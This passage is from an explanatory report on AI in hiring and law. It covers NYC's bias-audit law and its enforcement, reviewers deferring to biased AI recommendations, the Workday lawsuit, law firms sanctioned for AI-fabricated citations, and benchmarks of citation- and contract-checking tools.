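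Some tools only score applicants. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. This comparison can show a smaller disparity than the employer's actual decisions do. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top-scoring tenth, and this includes 12% of the men and 8% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 8/12, or 0.67.

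The published ratio may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. Employers that use the same tool can share one audit of their combined records, even if they hire for different kinds of job. Each must have contributed its own data, unless it has never used the tool before. Karvonen and Marks found that the racial gap in a model's decisions can depend heavily on the employer's prompt. An average over many employers could therefore hide a large gap at one of them.

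### Employers judge whether the law covers them

A program could check compliance with parts of this law by confirming that an employer has posted an audit, that the audit is less than a year old and that its ratios follow from its numbers. It could not determine whether an employer with no audit had broken the law. That depends on how much weight the employer's recruiters give the tool's output, so one company could need an audit while another using identical software does not.

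For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

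These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no posted audit might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might have an audit it kept private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs because of the law, which is perhaps the study's clearest sign that the law changed how anyone hired.

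The published results look too good to be representative. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, possibly most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer, and losing the case could cost far more than the city's fines. Because employers can withhold bad results, the published audits cannot show whether the law made hiring fairer.

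Published audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all the public audits they knew of as of early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned the bias audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, as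 Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The 17 were potential violations, and some might not have held up in a formal proceeding, but the difference between one and 17 is still large for two teams reviewing the same companies. DCWP did not use its formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The comparison also left out the employers most likely to be in breach. DCWP took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so all of them had at least tried to comply.

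To find the others, DCWP relied mainly on complaints. Its guidance asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, but applicants are unlikely to know these details when the employer hasn't disclosed that it uses a tool. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

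DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and depended on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, seek technical advice and review bias audits more closely. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. If applicants rarely complain because they don't know that a tool rejected them, better handling of complaints will leave most violations undiscovered.

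DCWP has become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency's funding and staff have grown under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official who had been commissioner for ten months by November 2026. WilmerHale also reports that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases, and that in September the agency announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over its treatment of workers. In October, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that relying on an algorithm does not excuse breaking the law, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). However, DCWP does not appear to have announced any fine or settlement under Local Law 144 in 2026.

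### When a person is supposed to decide

Local Law 144 exempts many employers that leave the decision to people. They need no bias audit if their recruiters give a tool's score no more weight than some other criterion and don't let it overrule their own conclusions. This exemption makes sense only if recruiters actually judge candidates for themselves.

British data protection law makes a similar distinction. It requires extra safeguards when a system makes a decision without meaningful human involvement and that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law, asked employers how they use automation in recruitment, and more than 30 took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on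 solely automated decisions and appeared to lack some of the required safeguards.

An employer can believe that its recruiters make all the hiring decisions when software makes some of them. Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50. The recruiter chooses among those 50, but the software alone has rejected the other 450. The ICO expects an employer that provides meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates at the same stage of hiring.

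The ICO describes its work as voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation. Employers willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator may be more careful than most, so the problem could be worse elsewhere. But about 30 volunteers are a poor basis for estimating how common the problem is.

### Reviewers who followed biased recommendations

Human review of every application does not guarantee independent judgement either. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then chose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which the participant chose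 him. In every remaining task, the participant had therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants did the first task without advice. In the next three, they saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system but that the researchers had simulated. One set was neutral, one was moderately biased, and one was severely biased and recommended candidates from only one group. The moderate bias either copied the average racial preferences of three real language models or reversed them. Half the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

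The table shows how often the recommendations favoured the White candidates, and the estimated percentage of tasks in which reviewers did the same.

| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | Reviewers, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | Reviewers, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
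| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| White candidates only | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 |
| Non-White candidates only | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

When the bias was moderate, the reviewers' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured White candidates 73.7% of the time and the reviewers did so 75.0% of the time, so human review removed none of the bias. Reviewers resisted severe bias somewhat, but still followed it in about 85% to 91% of tasks.

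Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were less influenced by them, but their preference for White candidates in high-status jobs still fell by about 45 points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Hiring experience did not significantly affect the results, though most participants had little.

As a possible remedy, the researchers had some participants take an implicit association test before reviewing résumés and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar ones in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first tended to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons between groups of participants was statistically significant. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems'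 hiring biases, study finds* (2025) made a stronger claim than the paper supports, announcing that bias dropped 13% when participants took the test first. Wilson and colleagues also did not report that the test made people less likely to follow the AI, which is the effect a reviewer of a biased tool would need.

The experiment may exaggerate how far a professional recruiter would defer to the AI. The participants had no stake in the result, and because the four main candidates were equally qualified, following the AI did not mean choosing a worse one. Using its advice to break a tie is reasonable in any single case, but breaking ties the same way across hundreds of vacancies causes harm. No participant saw enough decisions to notice the pattern, and real reviewers who see one vacancy at a time have the same difficulty.

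Without advice, the participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. An employer might therefore get more independent reviews by having recruiters record their own choices before they see the tool's. Wilson and colleagues did not test this, and it would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

### Suing the maker of the tool

Rejected applicants can also go to court. According to *Null Compliance*, Local Law 144 gives them no new right to sue but leaves their rights under other laws intact. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had brought no case of its own over an employer's use of AI. It did file a brief in support of the best-known private case, *Mobley v. Workday*.

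Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 150 jobs through its website, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, but in July 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating screening to it, as the National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* explains. In May 2025 the court conditionally certified a collective action on the age claims, which allows other older applicants to join.

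Three more plaintiffs have since joined the suit. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled on Workday's latest attempt to have parts of it dismissed, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs can pursue claims under California's employment discrimination law because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin held that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, rejecting its argument that its liability should depend on that of its customers. One plaintiff can also argue that the tools infer illness from clues such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and the theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures on its own staff. The plaintiffs had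 added both without permission, so the ruling does not settle whether either is valid.

Workday denies the allegations. In The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it says that its tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, and that its customers keep full control. The customers' control may not settle the matter, because participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues also had full control and mostly chose the candidates the AI recommended. The court has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the plaintiffs must show that the tools had a disparate impact.

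Plaintiffs can obtain evidence that Local Law 144 does not require employers to disclose, because each side in a US lawsuit can demand the other's internal records before trial, but lawsuits are slow. In early July 2026, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. By then the case was in its fourth year, and the court had not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

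## Law firms whose AI policies were not followed

Law firms also rely on people to check AI output. Their reviewers have an advantage over the recruiters who followed a biased tool's advice, because they can look up whether a cited case exists. Even so, two large American firms with written AI policies have filed briefs that cited invented cases.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most profitable law firms in the United States, represents the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company. US prosecutors have charged the owner of the wider Prince Group with wire fraud and other offences. On April 9, 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion with the federal bankruptcy court in New York, asking for some of the relief *ex parte*, meaning without first notifying the other side.

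Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represent Prince Group, found the errors. They told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, learned of the problem on April 16, a week after the filing. He phoned Boies Schiller the next day to apologise and wrote to the judge on April 18. His letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), acknowledged that some of the errors were AI fabrications and that lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policies.

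In a schedule attached to the letter, the firm corrected the errors one by one. It deleted the motion's claim that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code expressly lets a court grant relief "on an ex parte basis". That claim was a serious mistake because the firm was asking for exactly that kind of relief. The firm also replaced words it had wrongly attributed to a court, and corrected the volume, page and year of a decision.

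Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* counts roughly 40 corrections. That total includes corrections to other filings in the case, where the firm found clerical slips but no AI errors. Dietderich also attributed some of the motion's errors wholly or partly to people, without saying which ones, so the schedule does not show how many came from the AI tool.

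The letter describes the firm's safeguards in unusual detail.

| Safeguard | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Two training modules, which lawyers must complete before they can use AI tools | Before drafting: the training did not lead the people who prepared the motion to verify the AI's output. The letter does not say whether they had taken it |
| Tracking of who has completed the training | After training: the firm could see who had finished the modules, but not who had checked this motion |
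| An instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything", backed by an office manual that requires lawyers to check all AI output independently | During drafting: nobody followed it properly |
| A separate review of legal citations, whether or not a lawyer used AI | Before filing: the review missed the AI's errors and some human ones |

Besides writing a policy, the firm controlled access to the tools and kept records, but the letter describes only training records. A log of who had checked each citation against its source would have been more useful.

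The failure of the citation review is the most worrying. The AI policy depended on the drafters obeying it, but the review should have caught bad citations even when they did not. The letter does not say whether a reviewer looked up the cases and missed the errors or never looked them up. An emergency motion leaves little time for checking, though Dietderich did not offer that as an excuse.

Despite the errors, the judge let the liquidators start seeking American bank records on April 22 and recognised the foreign liquidation in June, according to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited and Paul Pretlove* (2026).

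### Goldberg Segalla's change of policy

Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 lawyers, changed its AI policy in the middle of a case. From July 2023, its lawyers could use AI only with prior approval from the IT department and the firm's leadership. On March 12, 2025, the firm replaced this rule with a requirement that lawyers "meticulously" review AI output. *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025) describes the letter to an Illinois court in which the firm gave these dates.

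The firm was defending the Chicago Housing Authority, which had lost a $24 million verdict over two children's exposure to lead paint. On March 17, five days after the policy changed, the firm filed a motion challenging the verdict. The motion cited *Mack v. Anderson*, supposedly an Illinois Supreme Court decision, on the central dispute about evidence at the trial. The opposing lawyers could not find the case, because ChatGPT had invented it.

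The approval rule had not kept invented law out of the firm's filings before the firm loosened its policy. The partner who supplied the citation had begun using ChatGPT on the case on January 6. A filing of January 8, for which she had also supplied drafts, contained seven wrong citations or false quotations, and a motion filed on February 6 cited another invented case. Nobody can tell whether the March motion would have been different if the rule had stayed in force.

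An approval rule works only if people ask for approval. Bloomberg Law's *How to Keep AI From Upsetting Counsel–Client Harmony* (2025) cites a security company's survey in which more than half of American office workers said they would disregard their employer's AI policy if a tool made their work easier. The survey did not focus on lawyers, and people may be bolder in a survey than at work.

The firm's review failed as its policies had, and the partners who drafted and signed the motion each relied on somebody else to read the sources. The partner who used ChatGPT for the draft knew that it could be wrong but said she had not realised it could invent entire cases. She expected several colleagues to review her work. The lead partner, who signed the motion, said he had checked it for typing errors and factual accuracy but could not have been expected to check more than 58 cases.

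The lead partner also told the court that he had no reason to suspect an invented case because the firm prohibited AI. But the policy in force when he signed the motion allowed AI with careful review. A ban may make reviewers less likely to check for AI errors if they assume that their colleagues obey it.

The opposing lawyer spent 59.5 hours uncovering the errors. By the court's count, the firm misrepresented authorities 14 times in its March motion. It claimed, for example, that the court in *Barry v. Owens-Corning* had approved reducing a damages award as excessive, when that court had refused to reduce it. The firm attributed only the two invented cases to AI and did not explain the other errors. Judge Thomas Cushing sanctioned the firm and the lead partner in December 2025.

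The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

### What software can check in a brief

Software could have caught some of these errors before filing. A database search would probably have found no *Mack v. Anderson*, and a text search would have shown that section 1519(b) does not contain the words the motion quoted. Neither search would have caught the misrepresentation of *Barry*, because it is a real case on the right subject.

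Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested AI systems on all three kinds of check. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them. Some citations matched no case or belonged to a different one. Others had the wrong page, a quotation with a word or two changed, or a false account of the court's holding. The researchers also added 300 AI-written statements about court holdings. The systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

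GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its alarms were correct. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, caught 63%, and 76% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, for every 100 errors, GPT-5 would raise about 122 false alarms and Claude Code about 20. A firm would have to choose between missing more errors and spending more time checking sound citations.

GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Page numbers for many cases appear only in commercial databases. Even checking whether a case exists depends on the database. CourtListener returned no result for 132 of the correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25%.

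False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in this dataset contained an error and most real briefs should contain far fewer. The test by Verma shows how much this matters. In legal briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of wrong page numbers and objected to 11.9% of sound citations. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, two of them with the wrong page. The expected results are

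- correct alarms: 2 × 0.827 ≈ 1.7
- false alarms: 98 × 0.119 ≈ 11.7

About seven out of eight alarms would be false, and a lawyer who keeps finding that the software is wrong may start to ignore it. Verma also explicitly told the models to verify that the cited page supported the claim. In briefs, this raised the share of wrong pages they caught by 7 to 36 percentage points but also produced more false alarms.

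Some commercial tools leave the final decision to the lawyer. LawSites' *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025) describes one that flags missing cases, formatting errors and cited passages whose meaning seems too far from the claim they are meant to support. It links each citation to its source so that the lawyer signing the brief can check it. Because the tool's report covers a particular brief, it is better evidence of checking than a training record. But a tool that compares meaning could miss a source that discusses the right topic and reaches the opposite conclusion, as in *Barry*.

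Legal research systems retrieve real sources before answering, which is meant to prevent false citations. *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025) reports an early test in which LexisNexis's AI system answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's answered 42%. *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports a later test, by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which legal research systems and ChatGPT were more accurate than lawyers. LexisNexis's and Westlaw's systems may have improved since the first test, but the second did not measure this because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did not take part.

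Newer general-purpose models have sometimes invented more cases than older ones. Liu and colleagues asked eight successive default versions of ChatGPT to write the same 92 legal documents. The share of false citations fell from around 25% in the GPT-3.5 versions to 1.2% in a GPT-4o version from 2024, then rose to 6.6% in GPT-5.1. The newer versions also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones, which gives a reviewer more work. The experiment did not include the GPT-6 models.

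### Checking contracts against a firm's own rules

In contract review, the policy is often a playbook that lists the clauses a company prefers, the fallback wording it will accept and the terms it usually rejects. The simplest way to apply it is to give a model the playbook and the contract and ask whether they conflict.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 95 guidelines from a real company's playbook and five real non-disclosure agreements. Given the guidelines and the contract, GPT-4.1 agreed with the company's legal team on 75.8% of the 475 decisions. A program that called every clause acceptable would have scored 86.5% but caught no problems. GPT-4.1 caught most of the problems, but between half and four-fifths of its alarms were false, depending on the contract.

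The researchers, who work for Fujitsu, then tested their own system, which divides the work between a model and a logic program:

1. A model rewrites each guideline as a precise condition that would make a clause unacceptable.
2. It breaks the condition into narrow true-or-false questions.
3. For each new contract, a model answers those questions and cites the relevant text.
4. The logic program combines the answers and decides whether the contract breaks the guideline.

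One illustrative guideline concerns information that a party discloses in conversation. If the contract requires written confirmation of such information, the deadline must be no more than ten days. Let O mean that the contract covers oral disclosures, W that it requires written confirmation, and T that the deadline is ten days or less. The contract breaks the guideline when

O and W and not T.

A contract that allows 30 days makes O and W true and T false, so the program flags it. The final step is automatic verification, but the third step still needs judgement because the model has to interpret the contract.

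PolicyGuard was right 93.4% of the time and gave the same answer in all ten repeated runs for 97% of decisions. GPT-4.1 with the simple prompt averaged 76.1% accuracy per run but was right on all ten runs for only 69.1% of decisions, so a lawyer who ran the same check twice could get different advice. PolicyGuard did much worse on a contract with only five breaches, where it missed about a third of them and just over half of its alarms were false.

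Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, came close to PolicyGuard without the added logic. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts, it scored 85.0% from the raw guidelines, against 87.1% for PolicyGuard running on the older Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about three decisions in 160. All these results come from one company's confidential playbook, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Negotiation is harder, because the model must also decide when to move to a fallback clause. micro1's *RedlineBench* penalises models that contradict business instructions, such as a budget cap, or offer fallbacks outside the stated limits. Each negotiation has four turns, so the model must respond to the other side's changes. *RedlineBench* found that Claude Fable 5 came closest to drafting as lawyers do, but that models still fell well short of lawyers, partly because they were worse at choosing which issues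 to contest and at adapting their position.

Models can also overlook risks that no playbook mentions. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested Japanese contract review by measuring how many points from an official commentary a model raised about each clause. Claude Opus 5.5, which also graded the answers, covered 48% of them. The other 52% are not all mistakes, because a reviewer might raise sensible points that the commentary omits.

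LawSites' *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports on a study of 30 drafting tasks in which lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.3%. A firm worried about a model departing from its playbook should therefore also measure how often its lawyers depart from it.

### The missing denominator

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of court documents that contain AI fabrications and similar errors. It listed 1,870 cases by August 11, 2026, according to Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*. The problem is widespread, but the total doesn't measure how often law firms' policies fail, because many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no firm policy to follow.

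A failure rate needs two numbers:

failure rate = AI-assisted filings with false authority / all AI-assisted filings,

counting only filings from firms with a policy. The first number is incomplete, because the database relies on contributors and nobody can report an error that nobody noticed. The second is unknown. In the Bloomberg Law survey, 63% of lawyers said they used generative AI in some way, but that does not reveal how many filings they produced with it. If firms with policies had filed 500 bad briefs, the failure rate would be 0.5% out of 100,000 AI-assisted filings and 0.01% out of five million.

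The database's growth is ambiguous for the same reason. If incidents double while AI-assisted filings triple, the failure rate falls by a third.

Courts also rarely learn of successful checks, such as a junior lawyer deleting an invented case from a draft. Sullivan & Cromwell's one known failure therefore doesn't show how well its policy worked before April 2026. The policy may have prevented hundreds of false citations, or lawyers may often have ignored it and been lucky that the AI's citations were correct.

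A firm could estimate its failure rate by choosing past AI-assisted briefs at random and checking every citation in them. Suppose it checks 300 briefs and finds no invented cases. If 1% of all its AI-assisted briefs contained one, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the firm would need to check about 3,000 briefs. Even then, it would not know how much the policy had reduced the rate.

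## How courts enforce the duty to check legal filings

At both Sullivan & Cromwell and the Illinois firm, opposing lawyers found the invented cases after the firm's own reviewers had missed them. American courts depend heavily on opposing lawyers to find such errors. They hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents, and a judge decides whether the signer deserves a penalty.

### What a signature certifies

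In US federal courts, the duty to check filings comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. At least one lawyer must sign every pleading and motion, or the party must sign if they have no lawyer (Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*). A lawyer who presents the document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. A federal appeals court held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite.

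When an opponent or the judge spots a problem, the judge usually issues an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The judge can reprimand the lawyer, impose a fine, make the lawyer pay the other side's costs, remove the lawyer from the case or refer the matter to the body that licenses lawyers. In extreme cases the judge can end the case by ruling against the lawyer's client. Rule 11 limits the penalty to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in the same position from similar conduct. It also makes the law firm jointly responsible except in "exceptional circumstances".

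Courts can enforce the rule that a cited case must support the claim, even though no program can fully check this. The opposing lawyers know the dispute, can read the cited cases, and benefit if the judge stops trusting the brief. The judge can decide whether a case supports the claim and can ask who read it and when.

However, opposing lawyers do not always catch false citations. In a dispute between IBSpot.com and Lifetime Well, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed IBSpot.com's false citations and was drafting an order to show cause, but waited to see what Lifetime Well would file. Lifetime Well's lawyers flagged only one nonexistent quotation. The Straits Times describes a Mississippi case in which lawyers on both sides cited cases that did not exist. The judge fined four of them a total of $8,000 and barred two from the court for two years.

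### A fine for the partner and none for the firm

On January 22, 2026, a partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in the state's Court of Chancery about advance payment of legal costs. Five days later, according to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's order to show cause, the defendants' lawyers pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law in the brief. The next day the partner admitted using AI to revise the text, attributed the failure to verify the citations to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief (Will, 2026).

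The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that people who manage an organisation on others' behalf almost always share its financial interests. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea. With the quotation marks gone, a program searching for invented quotations would have found nothing wrong. The defendants' lawyers sent the court a list of the remaining errors. The partner complained that the defendants' lawyers should have discussed the matter with him first, but Will held that there is nothing to negotiate about false citations.

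Will ordered the partner to explain who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal received, and whether any lawyer had read the cited text. The partner also had to say whether he had read the cases himself before filing the correction. The firm had to produce its AI policies, explain how it had communicated them, and show any exceptional circumstances that should excuse it from joint responsibility.

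In a ruling on November 13, 2026, Will fined the partner $2,500, which he had to pay personally, and did not sanction the firm, according to The Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). The firm had barred unapproved AI tools in March 2023 and adopted a fuller policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed its ethics training on AI by January 2026. Will concluded that the firm should not suffer because one lawyer had bypassed its controls.

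That lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He had been piloting a tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments, then left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Few people at the firm probably knew the policy better, so ignorance of it does not explain the breach. Will considered further training unnecessary because he had already completed several programmes on AI and taught others.

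Most of what outsiders know about the firm's controls comes from the firm itself. In August another law firm asked to submit information about what it called inconsistencies in that account (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*). Will decided the matter on written statements, without an evidentiary hearing.

### A firm that could not show its checks

Reaves Law Firm, in Memphis, had less to show a judge who asked similar questions. It was suing Baker Donelson, a much larger firm, for malpractice after losing an employment case in which Baker Donelson had represented it. Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026) reports that the judgment in the employment case was more than $3.6 million.

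Baker Donelson identified nine problematic authorities in Reaves's filings, according to TCPAWorld's *GENERATED, FILED, SANCTIONED* (2026). Within days, Reaves filed two more documents with similar faults. They also cited facts and paragraphs that did not exist in Reaves's own complaint. Anyone at the firm could have checked those citations without a legal database.

Chief Judge Sheryl Lipman ordered Reaves to confirm that each case existed and supported the claim, and to identify any steps it had taken to verify the cases before citing them. According to *A Policy Is Not Evidence* (Kavalir, 2026), Reaves replied with an internal email headed "Mandatory Ethical AI Training & Reporting Protocols for All Staff", which one person had sent to two others. Reaves did not show that anyone else had received the email or that any training had taken place. The firm also said that its general counsel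 had left, but its founder had signed the filings himself.

On June 2, 2026, Lipman ordered Reaves to pay Baker Donelson's costs of responding and to send the order to the district's other judges and the state's disciplinary counsel for lawyers. Kavalir argues that a record made at the time would have put Reaves in a very different position, even if the check it recorded had failed. That seems right about the firm's liability. A record would also have made it easier to tell whether someone had read the cases carelessly or no one had read them.

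### Warnings that did not work

The most severe of these penalties fell on a client. Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, a company that the toy maker Flycatcher was suing for trademark infringement in New York. Failla, the judge, recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* how he filed false citations three times:

1. In June 2025 he filed a motion to dismiss the case. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist, and he attributed invented quotations to others.
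2. In July he answered the order to show cause with a document that discussed the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and misquoted a well-known ruling on false citations. The words came from an article about the risks of ChatGPT on Goldberg Segalla's website.
3. In August, while awaiting a hearing on penalties, he submitted a proposed reply citing another nonexistent case. The case he meant to cite appeared correctly in earlier filings, including one of his own.

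Feldman told the court that he ran the first brief through three rounds of AI review, but admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself. He said he lacked the time to go to a law library and use a commercial database. Failla did not believe much of his account, but held that he would have broken Rule 11 even if all of it were true, because he had not read the cases.

The judge weighed whether Affable's lawyer had acted in bad faith, whether he had harmed others, whether the errors were part of a pattern, and whether he had corrected them and was likely to repeat them. On February 5, 2026, she entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a decision on the merits. A client generally bears the consequences of its lawyer's conduct.

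Joel MacMull, the lawyer who first reported the errors, represented another defendant and was also trying to have Flycatcher's case dismissed. He had told Feldman that professional ethics would require him to tell the court if Feldman did not. In October, Failla awarded him $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to The National Law Review (2026), and reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report each other's false citations. Such awards give lawyers a financial reason to check, though MacMull waited more than a year for his.

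### Whether a policy should protect the firm

Before Richards Layton, Butler Snow had also benefited from a policy that one of its partners ignored. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025), the firm was defending the former head of Alabama's prisons, and a partner added five false citations from ChatGPT to two motions. Since June 2023 the firm had required written permission to use such tools for research, followed by a full check. The leader of the partner's group said he had never received a request for permission.

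Judge Anna Manasco released the firm because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct, including warnings and policies. She treated the partner's disregard of those warnings and policies as evidence of extreme recklessness. She also punished the lawyer who signed and filed the motions and the group's leader, whose name appeared on them. Neither of them had known about the AI, but they had not checked the citations.

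The two firms avoided penalties under different law. Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence before trial, so Manasco had to rely on the court's inherent power, which required bad faith or something close to it. Under the Delaware rule, by contrast, a firm shares responsibility unless circumstances are exceptional. In both cases, the firm's policy reduced its liability even though it had not prevented the false citations.

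There is a reasonable argument for this treatment. A firm can't watch every lawyer all the time, and the person who signs a brief is best placed to make sure somebody has read the cases. Protecting firms also rewards them for approving safer tools and training their staff, and it may make them more willing to investigate. Butler Snow paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and the reviewers found no other fabricated citations.

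A firm that expects credit for reasonable precautions has most reason to adopt ones a judge will recognise, such as a policy and a training course, while the prospect of a penalty for every false citation gives it reason to adopt whatever prevents them. Butler Snow did not promise a compulsory pre-filing review of authorities until the false citations came to light. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that Gordon Rees, another large firm, adopted a similar rule in September 2025 after one of its lawyers had filed suspected AI fabrications. The bankruptcy court then imposed no additional penalty on the firm, on condition that it carried out further training, according to *Jackson Hospital & Clinic* (2025).

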